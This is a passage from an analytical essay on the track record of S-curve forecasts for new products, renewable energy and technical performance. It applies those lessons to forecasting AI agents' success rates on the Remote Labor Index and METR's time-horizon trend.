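Other information about the product can improve the starting estimate. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that the longer the time between a product's development and its launch, the lower its p and the longer it took to reach peak sales. Including this incubation time in a Bayesian model significantly improved forecasts made early in a product's life.

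*Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), which applies a Bayesian Bass model to the adoption of new technology, warns that all estimation methods are unreliable when only a few observations are available. It describes updating forecasts over time as the main benefit of Bayesian diffusion models. The starting assumptions largely determine the early forecasts, but the paper notes that researchers have paid less attention to choosing them.

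### Products that failed

Nearly all of this evidence comes from products that succeeded. Goodwin and colleagues warn of survivor bias in forecasting by analogy, because only successful products have a sales history long enough to give reliable estimates. The averages in Golder and Tellis's study also describe products that took off.

Studying only products that took off biases forecasts most near the start of the curve. Suppose 100 new products each reach 1.5% of potential buyers in their fifth year, and 40 take off soon afterward while 60 never do. A researcher who studies only the 40 will conclude that a product at 1.5% is about a year from take-off, but each of the 100 products has a 60% chance of never taking off. The average error of 1.9 years for predictions made at launch does not measure that risk.

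Data requirements also remove many products before a test begins. Of the 97 goods in the electronics database, Goodwin and colleagues used 44. They left out products with no recorded sales. They also did not take parameters from a past product if it had fewer than five sales figures (a minimum based on Heeler and Hustad's work), lacked data from its early years, or could not be fitted by a Bass curve with sensible parameters. Some of the 53 excluded goods may have sold well, so exclusion does not mean that a product failed.

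Goodwin and colleagues defend the last of these exclusions by arguing that a manager would also screen out unusual products before forecasting. That is reasonable for the old products, but a manager cannot screen the new one this way, because no one yet knows whether its sales will follow a Bass curve.

Missing early years cause a separate bias. If the data for a past product start after its launch, its sales seem to have risen faster than they did. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 2006 study that found this can lead forecasters to substantially underestimate the time to peak sales. They also tried a set of published parameters corrected for this bias. The average error was 69.0%, much lower than with the uncorrected set in the table but no better than with one past product picked at random.

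### Which curve forecasts best

The Bass model has many alternatives. In *Technological forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) counted 29 models that the literature recommends for forecasting how a technology spreads. They sorted the models into three classes by when the curve reaches its inflection point, where growth is fastest. A logistic curve always reaches it at half its ceiling and a Gompertz curve at about 37%, while more flexible models can put it at different heights. To help choose among the models, they used how well each one fits the data and how stable it is, and they also considered combining models.

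No curve has proved best for young products in general, partly because the tests are so small. In their 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues found that many researchers illustrate a new method on a handful of data points instead of testing it on many products. One team reported better forecasts from an elaborate simulation of the market for a brand of golf club, but it had tested them on three data points, apparently without comparing them with another method.

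Making a model more realistic has not reliably improved its forecasts. A forecaster might let the ceiling depend on price or on the state of the economy, since both affect how many people will buy. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 2001 review by Meade and Islam that found no gain in accuracy from this, because the forecaster then has to predict the price and the economy too.

The electronics test suggests that the choice of curve causes less error than the choice of parameters. When Goodwin and colleagues fitted Bass curves to each product's complete sales, the error was 13.7%, which includes random year-to-year variation and any mismatch between the curve and the product. The best practical forecasts used the same curve and had errors of more than 50%. A better curve could remove part of the 13.7%, but most of the difference between the two errors comes from not knowing the parameters p and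 q in advance.

According to the 2014 review, nearly all the work in this literature is on single-number forecasts, and prediction intervals are rare. The uncertainty that researchers do report may be too low. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Srinivasan and Mason, which found that maximum likelihood estimation, a common way to fit the Bass model, seriously understated the standard errors of the model's parameters p, q and m. The literature therefore shows the typical size of forecast errors, but gives almost no evidence on whether outcomes fell within the stated intervals as often as they should have.

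In the 2026 test on household solar panels, models with a different structure did much better than the Bass curve. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* compares several models over the same five quarters. The Bass model, which used only the total number of adopters in each quarter, had an average error of 47.2%. A hazard model fitted to individual households had an average error of 21.8%, and a model of how households decide whether and when to buy had one of 15.6%.

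The comparison covers one market over little more than a year, and the model that performed best is the paper's own. But adoption was still at an early stage, when forecasters most need an alternative to curve fitting. Golder and Tellis's hazard model similarly used prices as well as penetration. Both studies predicted early adoption using information about buyers or prices that a curve fitted only to past sales leaves out.

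## How early forecasts of energy and technical performance turned out

Forecasters also fit S-curves to energy technologies and to measures of technical performance, such as a lamp's brightness per watt. Statisticians record installed power capacity every year, so old energy forecasts are easy to check. Some were far too low and others far too high.

### A ceiling that wind and solar passed

Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity up to 2015, when there were 433 gigawatts (GW) of wind and 230 GW of solar. The fitted ceilings (95% confidence intervals) were 640–832 GW for wind and 314–397 GW for solar. A single curve for both levelled off at about 1,600 GW around 2030. A more optimistic version, which treated industry associations' forecasts up to 2020 as data, had a limit of about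 1,800 GW.

At the end of 2025 the world had 1,291 GW of wind and 2,397 GW of solar, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026). The combined total is twice the optimistic limit. Countries added 514 GW of solar in 2025 alone, more than the top of the 2017 interval for all the solar power the world would ever have.

Hansen and colleagues were responding to a real slowdown. Solar capacity grew by 75% in 2011, 43% in 2012, 38% in 2013 and 28% in 2014. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls as capacity nears the ceiling, so they took the slowdown as a sign that the ceiling was close. But capacity grew by 29% in 2015 and by an average of 26% a year over the next ten years. An exponential forecast would have been much too high. At the 35–42% a year they fitted for it, the 2015 capacity would have grown to between 4,600 and 7,600 GW by 2025.

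They had checked their method on older technologies. Using data from before 1985, they fitted curves to European hydropower and global nuclear power, and reported ceilings within 20% of the actual ones. The test was easy because, by their own estimates, hydropower had passed its midpoint in the late 1960s and nuclear power in 1982 or 1983. The nuclear result was also sensitive to the cutoff year. A least-squares logistic fitted to the five-yearly capacity figures in their appendix has a ceiling of about 420 GW if the data run to 1985, but only about 155 GW if they stop at 1980. Nuclear capacity levelled off at about 370 GW.

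Soon after publication, Kristoffer Rypdal, a mathematician at the University of Tromsø, objected in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred* (2018) that the existing data were not enough to distinguish exponential from logistic growth. His opponents replied that the 2016 figures strengthened their case, but agreed that only future data could settle the question. In *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (2018), Rypdal also tried a power law, in which growth slows but never stops. Solar's average growth rate since 2015 has been a little below its rate at that time, so it fits neither the original exponential curve nor the original logistic one.

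Two papers wrongly described European solar power as close to saturation. The 2017 paper gave it a ceiling of 95–104 GW. Two years later, *Outlook of solar energy in Europe based on economic growth characteristics*, by Madsen and Hansen, reported 110 GW, already above that ceiling, and again found clear signs of saturation. Europe was then generating about 120 terawatt-hours of solar electricity a year. IRENA's figures for 2024 imply about 340 terawatt-hours.

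Scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA) also consistently underestimated solar growth, according to *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of how solar and wind installations will be replaced as they age. The study suggests that even the agency's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 may be conservative for solar. However, the IEA's lower scenarios are not pure forecasts, because they typically assume that governments keep their current policies, and many governments strengthened theirs.

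### Energy sources replacing one another

The best-known forecasts in the other direction came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as competitors for a share of the world's energy. If F is the share of the newer of two sources, their model is

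ln(F / (1 − F)) = at + b

The left side is the log-odds of the share, so each substitution plots as a straight line over time, with slope a. With more than two sources, an older source stops gaining share once newer ones start to replace it, and then declines. Researchers at the institute found that a new source had historically needed about 60 years to win half of the US market and about 100 years to win half of the world market.

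Marchetti and Nakicenovic stressed that the curves fit past data well and that major political events seemed to have little effect on them. The extended curves showed coal continuing to lose share while gas, and later nuclear power, took over.

Nuclear power at first grew as the 1979 model predicted. Capacity rose from 16 GW in 1970 to 318 GW in 1990, according to Hansen and colleagues. Growth then almost stopped, with capacity reaching 373 GW in 2012 and, by IRENA's count, 407 GW in 2025. Nuclear plants made up about 10% of the world's generating capacity in 2000 and 3.9% in 2025. The drop in share exaggerates the decline, because much of the new capacity is solar, which produces less electricity per gigawatt. These figures also cover only electricity, while the model covers all energy. Still, the model predicted that nuclear power would gain share for most of a century, and it stalled after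 about three decades.

Coal did not decline as forecast either. China alone added 83 GW of coal power in 2025, and fossil fuels still account for 44.5% of the world's generating capacity. Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, has criticized the substitution model because the shares of the main fuels stopped following its curves after the 1970s.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic used the same curve as Hansen and colleagues, but their substitution formula assumes that a new source will approach 100% of the market unless a newer one displaces it. Hansen and colleagues instead estimated the limit from the data. Nuclear power has practically unlimited resource potential, as Hansen and colleagues point out, but it levelled off at a small share because of cost, politics and public acceptance, which the substitution formula does not include.

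### Forecasting the top speed instead of the ceiling

More recent work avoids estimating the ceiling. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, fitted S-curves to each country and looked for countries where growth had stopped accelerating. For onshore wind, the fastest yearly gain in a typical country was 0.8% of its total electricity supply, with the middle half of countries between 0.6% and 1.1%. Cherp and colleagues also found that countries that started later moved through the early phases faster but did not reach a higher maximum growth rate.

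The top speed is easier to estimate than the ceiling. For a logistic curve with growth rate k and ceiling L, it is

G = kL / 4

Curves fitted to incomplete data tend to underestimate L and overestimate k, and the two errors partly cancel when L and k are multiplied. In the earlier example of a Bass curve with typical fitting biases, the fitted peak in yearly sales was only 2% above the true figure.

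Several of the same researchers later turned this into a forecasting method called PROLONG, described in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026). They date each country's take-off, the point where erratic growth becomes steady, which typically happens when the technology supplies about 1% of electricity. They discard earlier data as uninformative about later growth. From the remaining data they estimate k, and for countries past their midpoint they also estimate G.

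To forecast world growth from country records, Jakhmola and colleagues simulated 13,000 worlds for each technology, each with 150 countries that take off at different times. They trained a machine-learning model to predict a world's later growth from its countries' early records. Some simulated countries grow in two bursts, because real countries often speed up again after a slowdown, usually when policy changes. These second bursts also weaken the 2021 result, since a country whose growth has levelled off may not yet have reached its maximum growth rate.

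The table shows a hindcast using data up to 2015, the year Hansen and colleagues' data ended. The figures are shares of the world's electricity in 2023.

| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential fitted to world data | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic fitted to world data | 5% | 1.5% |
| PROLONG, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| PROLONG, middle half of its range | 7.1–8.8% | 3.6–6.3% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

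For solar, the exponential forecast was more than double the actual figure, and the logistic forecast was less than a third of it. PROLONG was within about 10% for both technologies, although actual wind power fell just outside the middle half of its forecast range. Jakhmola and colleagues repeated the test from several starting years and with three technologies that have mostly finished spreading: gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones. PROLONG had smaller errors than the simple fits each time. For wind and solar, its average error was below 0.5 on a symmetric scale for most horizons from 1 to 30 years. An error of 0.5 means a forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.7. The simple fits often had errors above 1.0, which is a factor of three.

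These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. Jakhmola and colleagues designed it after seeing what happened to wind and solar, including the second bursts that it allows for. They also used hindcasts to choose which kind of simulated growth to train on for each technology. Forecasts for one technology from successive starting years also overlap, so they are not independent tests, a problem that *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes in hindcasts of costs.

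PROLONG's forecasts for 2030 will be a fairer test. Its median forecast is that solar will supply 12.3% of the world's electricity. According to IRENA, solar supplied 6.8% in 2024, up about 1.3 percentage points in a year. At that pace, it would reach about 14.6% in 2030, close to the 75th percentile of PROLONG's range. The median may therefore be too low, though by much less than earlier forecasts were.

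### A technology that started near zero

Green hydrogen is a harder case because it has hardly any growth record. Producers make it by splitting water with renewable electricity in machines called electrolyzers. In 2022 Adrian Odenweller and colleagues estimated how fast electrolyzer capacity could grow. Jakhmola and colleagues point out that they had no data to fit a ceiling to, so they took one from outside the data. *Endogenous learning for green hydrogen in a sector-coupled energy model for Europe*, which models the cheapest way to meet European emission limits, cites their estimate as a warning that the fast growth in its own scenarios up to 2030 may be infeasible.

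Developers' announcements suggested much faster growth. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, tracked 190 green hydrogen projects over three years and found that developers finished on schedule only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023. Over the same period, the capacity announced for 2030 nearly tripled. A later update from the Austrian university IT:U, *Hydrogen project evaluation*, puts on-time delivery at 4%, or 0.5 GW out of more than 12 GW.

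A forecast that took the announcements at face value would have been about 14 times too high for 2023 and 25 times too high in the update. Jakhmola and colleagues say that industry forecasts built from project data are usually more accurate than their own method for horizons under five years. This is probably true for wind and solar, where developers have long experience and most projects have buyers. Hydrogen announcements were mostly plans that companies hoped to carry out if subsidies and customers appeared.

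### Twelve curves in 2,148 towns

Forecasts for small areas can be tested many more times than forecasts for the whole world. Zielonka, Wen and Trutnevyte (2023), in *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level*, used records of solar panels, heat pumps and battery electric cars in all 2,148 Swiss municipalities. For each municipality and technology, they fitted 12 S-curves, six with one growth phase and six with two. They hid the latest years, forecast them, and repeated this with one more year of data each time. They forecast up to ten years ahead for solar panels and heat pumps, and up to four for cars.

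Single fitted curves levelled off too low, for both near and distant years. Zielonka and colleagues got better results by grouping each municipality with others whose past growth looked similar. They rescaled the group's fitted curves to the municipality's latest value and used the median and spread of those curves as the forecast. The median was more accurate than the single fits for every type of curve and all three technologies, even though they had removed the worst 2% of the single fits' errors before averaging.

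The less common Bertalanffy and Richards curves were more accurate on average than the logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves, probably because they need not be symmetric. The Bertalanffy curve grows fastest at about 30% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic, so it has more growth left after its steepest point. But its forecast ranges were sometimes so narrow that the real values risked falling outside them, while curves with two growth phases often had ranges too wide to be useful. Zielonka and colleagues therefore combined all 12 curves, weighting each by its past performance in the municipality being forecast.

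*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, a follow-up, tested 72 versions of the method on national data for 2017–2022. The weighted mix of versions beat each individual version, and the logistic versions did worst on average. Still, solar power, heat pumps and electric cars mostly grew faster than the mix's median forecast, while biogas grew more slowly.

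In the Swiss test, Zielonka and colleagues did not fit curves to the municipalities closest to zero. They excluded those where any of the last three yearly values was zero, growth had stalled, or the numbers had halved within a year. This removed 2.5% of municipalities for solar panels but 16.6% for electric cars, the newest of the three technologies. For the excluded municipalities, they used average growth rates from the rest of the country.

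### Forecasting performance

Measures of how well a technology works are closer to a benchmark score than capacity or sales, which measure how widely people use it. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, collected such performance measures for 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, using one measure per market, such as lumens per watt for lamps. Some records went back more than a century.

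A technology's performance often stays flat for years and then jumps. The Step And Wait model predicts how long the next flat period will last and how large the next jump will be. It estimates both partly from the technology's own history and partly from that of other technologies. The average flat period lasted almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs and less than two for fiber optics.

Sood and colleagues held out the last five years of data for each technology and compared nine forecasting methods on them. One was a naive method that assumed performance would not change. The table gives the median error for the main methods, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale. An error of 31% means that the higher of the forecast and the real value was 31% above the lower.

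| Method | Past performance only | With extra variables |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 22% | 14% |
| No change | 27% | not applicable |
| Logistic | 31% | 36% |
| Bass | 32% | 75% |
| Gompertz | 36% | 38% |
| Exponential | 57% | 35% |

When the methods used only past performance, predicting no change beat every S-curve and the exponential. Adding variables such as the year of a technology's introduction and the number of its competitors helped Step And Wait but made the S-curves worse, and the Bass curve much worse.

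Only two of the 25 technologies, fiber optics and wireless data transfer, came close to doubling in performance every 18 months, the rate given in one form of Moore's law. Magnetic storage, the technology behind the similar Kryder's law, took 28 months to double.

The advantage of Step And Wait is smaller than it looks in the table. On a second measure, which scales errors to the level of performance, it tied with the logistic, Gompertz and exponential models when all of them had the extra variables. Allowing for irregular jumps also did not clearly improve on the logistic by itself. Without the extra variables, two other models with such jumps had errors of 30% and 51%, the first close to the logistic's error and the second much worse.

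There are also reasons to doubt how far the result extends. Five years is a short period for a technology that improves once every 20 years, and it makes a forecast of no change look good. Nearly all the technologies were tested on the years 2005 to 2009, so one unusual period could have affected all of those tests. Counting only products on sale makes progress look more step-like than it was in the laboratory. Sood and colleagues list the small number of markets and the lack of data on research spending and prices among the study's limitations.

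A median also hides the cases that matter most to someone waiting for a breakthrough. For LED lamps, every model was off by a factor of at least three, and Step And Wait by a factor of four. The most likely explanation is that LEDs improved much faster in those five years than their history suggested. A company that made older types of lamps would have needed an accurate forecast for LEDs far more than one for incandescent bulbs, where the error was 5%.

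### Why errors ran in both directions

Whether a forecast turns out too high or too low depends largely on what happened just before it was made. Curves fitted while growth is accelerating end up too high because they miss the coming slowdown, especially if they assume exponential growth. Curves fitted during a pause end up too low because the pause looks like the approach to a ceiling. This happened twice with European solar power, where growth paused and then resumed. A better curve would not fix this, because a short series cannot show whether a pause will last.

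The more accurate methods also used data from related cases. PROLONG used countries that had adopted early, the Swiss forecasts used towns with similar histories, and Step And Wait used other technologies. When Sood and colleagues fitted the S-curves and the exponential to each technology separately, the results were generally worse than when they fitted all the technologies together. By contrast, forecasts borrowed from older products in the consumer electronics test had errors of around 50%, probably because the older products were too different. A videocassette recorder has little in common with a smartphone, whereas each Swiss forecast drew on towns where the same technology had already grown in a similar way.

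Sood and colleagues shifted the competing curves to pass through the last known value, which also generally made them more accurate. A curve that fits the whole history reasonably well can still be far from the latest value, and a forecast for next year then starts with that error.

None of these methods helps much with forecasting a technology that has not yet taken off. Jakhmola and colleagues date the global take-off of solar power to 2010, when it first supplied more than 0.15% of the world's electricity, and they exclude each country's data from before its own take-off. The reference technologies they tested all spread widely. A forecaster in 2005 would have had to guess whether solar power would take off at all, and these hindcasts do not measure how often such guesses are right.

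## Whether that record applies to agents' success rates

A forecaster who wants a crossing date for agents can plot the best scores so far on the log-odds scale, draw a straight line through them, and read off when the line reaches the threshold. The method depends on four premises:

1. The best score on a benchmark follows an S-curve over time.
2. The ceiling of that curve is 100%.
3. The growth rate, in log-odds units a month, stays constant.
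4. The benchmark keeps measuring the same thing in the same way.

Many of the failed forecasts for consumer products and energy had the wrong ceiling. Agents might seem easier to forecast because a success rate cannot go above 100%. The Remote Labor Index makes it possible to check whether they are.

### Forecasting the index from its early scores

Suppose a forecaster in spring 2026 used two scores, 2.5% for Manus and 4.17% for Opus 4.6. If the scores are four months apart, the slope is 0.13 log-odds units a month. Extending that trend gives about 8% for July 2026, 12% to 13% for November, and 50% in February 2028.

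The real gap between the index's launch and the release of Opus 4.6 was shorter, about 3.3 months, which makes the slope 0.16. The index launched at the end of October 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*, and Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The table compares several curves through the same two scores. July 1 is the day *Show me the money*, an AI newsletter, listed Fable 5's result, and November 9 is the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

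| Curve | July 1, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, counting in whole months | 7.8% | 12.5% | February 2028 |
| Logistic, exact dates | 8.4% | 15.4% | October 2027 |
| Exponential, exact dates | 8.6% | 16.7% | June 2027 |
| Gompertz, exact dates | 7.6% | 12.0% | December 2028 |
| Straight line in percentage points, exact dates | 6.5% | 8.7% | 2033 |
| Best actual score | 15.8% | 41.3% | not by November 9 |

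The exponential has no ceiling, yet it differs from the logistic by only 0.2 percentage points in July and 1.3 in November. Every curve was far too low on both dates, so none of them would have given an accurate forecast.

The error looks smaller when measured in time. The logistic with exact dates reaches 15.8% in mid-November 2026 and 41.3% in late July 2027. Agents reached those scores four and a half and eight and a half months earlier. The logistic reaches the break-even points of a $600 project, 13% and 30%, in early October 2026 and April 2027, about three and five months after agents passed them. A company planning a year ahead could tolerate the three-month error.

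The July error also depends on a single model. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round of tests, and the line gives 8.4%. If the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 a few weeks earlier, 8.3% would have been the best published score in July, and the forecaster would have trusted a line that would soon be wrong by 26 percentage points.

Using different early scores would have changed the forecast more than using a different curve. According to Scale Labs, Opus 4.5 scored 3.75%, or nine projects, compared with ten for Opus 4.6. A forecaster who preferred to compare two models from the same family would have drawn a line through those scores and predicted a 50% success rate in early 2032.

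### An organizer's view in June

In mid-June 2026, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a research lead at Scale AI who worked on the index, told a human-resources magazine, "After six months we are still seeing less than 5%" (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*). 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, paraphrases her as saying that she did not expect agents to improve quickly. Fable 5's score came out about two weeks after the interview.

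Her description of the results was accurate, but the record was flat partly because of a gap in testing. Scale Labs says it cannot test new agents often, partly because of the cost of having people grade every project. The best published score stayed at 4.17% until the July round, which covered three newer models at once. Forecasters of European solar power made a similar mistake when they interpreted a pause in growth as a sign that it was nearing a ceiling.

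Sehwag also advised companies to base decisions on proof, not projections. That is sensible advice for deciding whether to hand over a project today, but it doesn't help with next year's hiring plan, because assuming that agents won't change is also a projection. On the index, that assumption would have meant forecasting 4.17% for both July and November, which is worse than any forecast in the table.

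### The shape of the curve

Any score that keeps rising toward a maximum has to slow down eventually. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, notes that the best score on the index has doubled roughly every three months and warns against projecting that pace to 2030. The pace cannot last even until spring 2027, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83% in February, and it would pass 100% in March.

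That rules out an exponential, but it does not make the logistic right. The model of a project as a chain of steps in fact implies a different S-curve. Suppose a project has n steps and the agent's error rate per step, ε, is small and falls by a constant percentage each month, so that ε = ε₀e^(−ct). The success rate is then

p = (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nε) = e^(−nε₀e^(−ct))

This is a Gompertz curve. It has a better theoretical justification here than the logistic, but its forecast for November was further off. A test with two starting points is weak evidence about which curve is right in general, but it is a reason not to rely on theoretical justification when choosing one.

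A more practical objection is that the best score moves in steps. In the study of 25 technologies by Sood and colleagues, predicting no change beat every S-curve when the methods used only past performance. Predicting no change was also better on the index for a while. A logistic curve through the scores for October 2025 and July 2026, using exact dates, gives 32% for late October 2026. The best score was then 21.3%, so repeating July's 15.8% would have been closer. Two and a half weeks later Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and the curve, at 35%, was the better forecast again.

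A smooth curve can still be useful as an average if the forecaster allows for the size of the jumps. Fable 5.2's jump from the previous best score equaled about three and a half months of progress at the average pace since launch. A forecaster who knew that pace exactly could still have missed a crossing date by that much.

### The ceiling

Forecasts that assumed a ceiling of 100% have failed before, as when nuclear power stalled at a small share of the energy market. Agents' success rates could also stall below 100%, because some projects may stay out of reach. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

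The grading may also lower the ceiling. An agent passes if its work is at least as good as one particular professional's, and a second professional given the same brief would not always pass. Having other freelancers redo some of the 240 projects would show what a competent person scores, a more meaningful reference point than 100%.

None of this explains the forecast's error. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 50% reduces the November forecast from 15.4% to 14.3%, which is further from the actual score. Misjudging the ceiling ruined forecasts of wind and solar capacity, but it hardly matters for agents while their scores are low.

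### The growth rate

The line was too low because its slope was too shallow. Based on exact dates, the best score rose by 0.16 log-odds units a month up to Opus 4.6, then by 0.31 a month both up to Fable 5 and from there to Fable 5.2.

Some of the apparent acceleration could be luck, since Opus 4.6 beat Manus by only four projects. One more success for Opus 4.6 would have raised the November forecast to 21%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 11%, both far below 41.3%.

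Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also provides independent evidence that AI progress has sped up. It finds a clear acceleration in several of its four measures of capability at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI adds that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks where correctness is hard to check, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) is easiest to use when a program can check the answer.

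Extrapolating from only the most recent pace would have given an almost exact forecast for November 9, though partly by luck. A line drawn in July 2026 through the scores of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 would have reached 41.6% on that date. On October 23 the same line was at 37.5%, 16 points above the best score so far, and a forecaster would have had good reason to abandon it.

Earlier forecasters did badly when they extended a recent slowdown in solar power, and when they relied on the longer record for electronics, because new devices spread faster than old ones. Growth rates have both risen and fallen, so the record doesn't support assuming a constant rate.

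### The test itself

Forecasters of installed capacity rarely had to worry about changes in how it was measured, because a gigawatt meant the same thing in 2015 and 2025. But an agent's success rate depends partly on the software and budget that testers give it, and the index's organizers improved both before July 2026.

Clients get better software too, so it is reasonable to include those gains in a forecast of what agents can do in practice. But the forecaster then has to assume that the software will keep improving as fast as the models. Past technologies offer little guidance on this, which is one reason agents are harder to forecast than solar panels.

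### METR's time-horizon trend

The best-known forecast of agents' abilities uses time horizons instead of success rates. In March 2025 METR found that the length of software task the best models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) restated that figure when it revised its tasks in January. In the 2025 paper, METR extended the trend and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

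The best model at the time had a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought that to about seven hours by November 2026. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Progress may have sped up in 2024, according to the original paper, and by the next summer others had measured the speedup. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every 210 days would bring that to about 11 hours by November 2026, and doubling every 135 days would bring it to about 25 hours. As with the index, the recent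 pace gave the better forecast.

These figures are on slightly different scales because METR changed its tasks. A rise from about five hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 27 hours a year later implies a doubling time of almost five months, which is hard to reconcile with 3.6 months unless the new tasks give lower horizons than the old ones.

The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in those times, including failed human attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

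A crossing date depends on both. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it moves the date by more than four months either way. Starting from 27 hours, a model would reach METR's threshold of a month of work (167 hours) around September 2027, but the date could be as early as that spring or as late as the start of 2028. The seven-month doubling time from March 2025 put it in mid-2029. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

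A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimates the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed the easier range by March 2025, and horizons then grew faster, so the underlying improvement has probably accelerated more than the doubling times suggest.

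### Forecasts that allowed for a speed-up

On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

Within weeks METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November are only a little above her median. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but her January forecast has held up better than she expected in March.

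Others overestimated progress. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. Aaron Staley compared the scenario *AI 2027* with results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The scenario's trend required 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best score was about 75%.

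Govind Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used hindcasts on 38 language models to compare six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Some methods predicted a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as the Elo rating a model earns when people compare chatbots' answers, and then predicted the score from that. For their forecasts, the researchers chose a method that predicts Elo rating from release date and then score from Elo rating.

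Pimpale and colleagues forecast that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the test, and that agents with little custom software would solve 54%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved about 81%, and about 74% in a minimal agent with only a command line, the nearest match to the second forecast. The first forecast was therefore about 6 points too high and the second about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected custom software to help much more than it did by then. They had also warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the benefit of letting models compute for longer on each answer. That omission is a likely reason for the larger error.

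### A forecast from 60,000 worker evaluations

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, made a forecast for paid work across most of the US economy. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation and used GPT-4 to pick those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks, they wrote 12,078 examples, and five of 41 models attempted each example. Workers with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

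On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. For work better than an average worker's, they project 78% to 91%.

A straight line in log-odds gives nearly the same answer. Going from 60% to 70% in 15 months is a slope of 0.03 a month, which leads to about 92% in 2030. The line reaches 78% at the end of 2026, so repeating the survey could soon test the forecast.

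That slope is about a ninth of the Remote Labor Index's average since launch. At 0.03 units a month, going from 2.5% to 41.3% would take more than nine years, but agents did it in just over one. The survey covers an earlier period and uses text answers instead of finished files, which may partly explain the gap. Raters also vary, and if some reject good work, the ceiling is below 100% and progress looks slower as scores approach it.

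Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest estimate. This is consistent with success rates rising only 10 points in 15 months, because task length matters little in their data. A task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, so doubling the length lowers them by 0.08. Models gain 0.03 a month, so they make up that difference in 2.7 months. Converting METR's figure into a crossing date for paid work therefore requires knowing how quickly success falls with length. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall with length at all, so the conversion is impossible.

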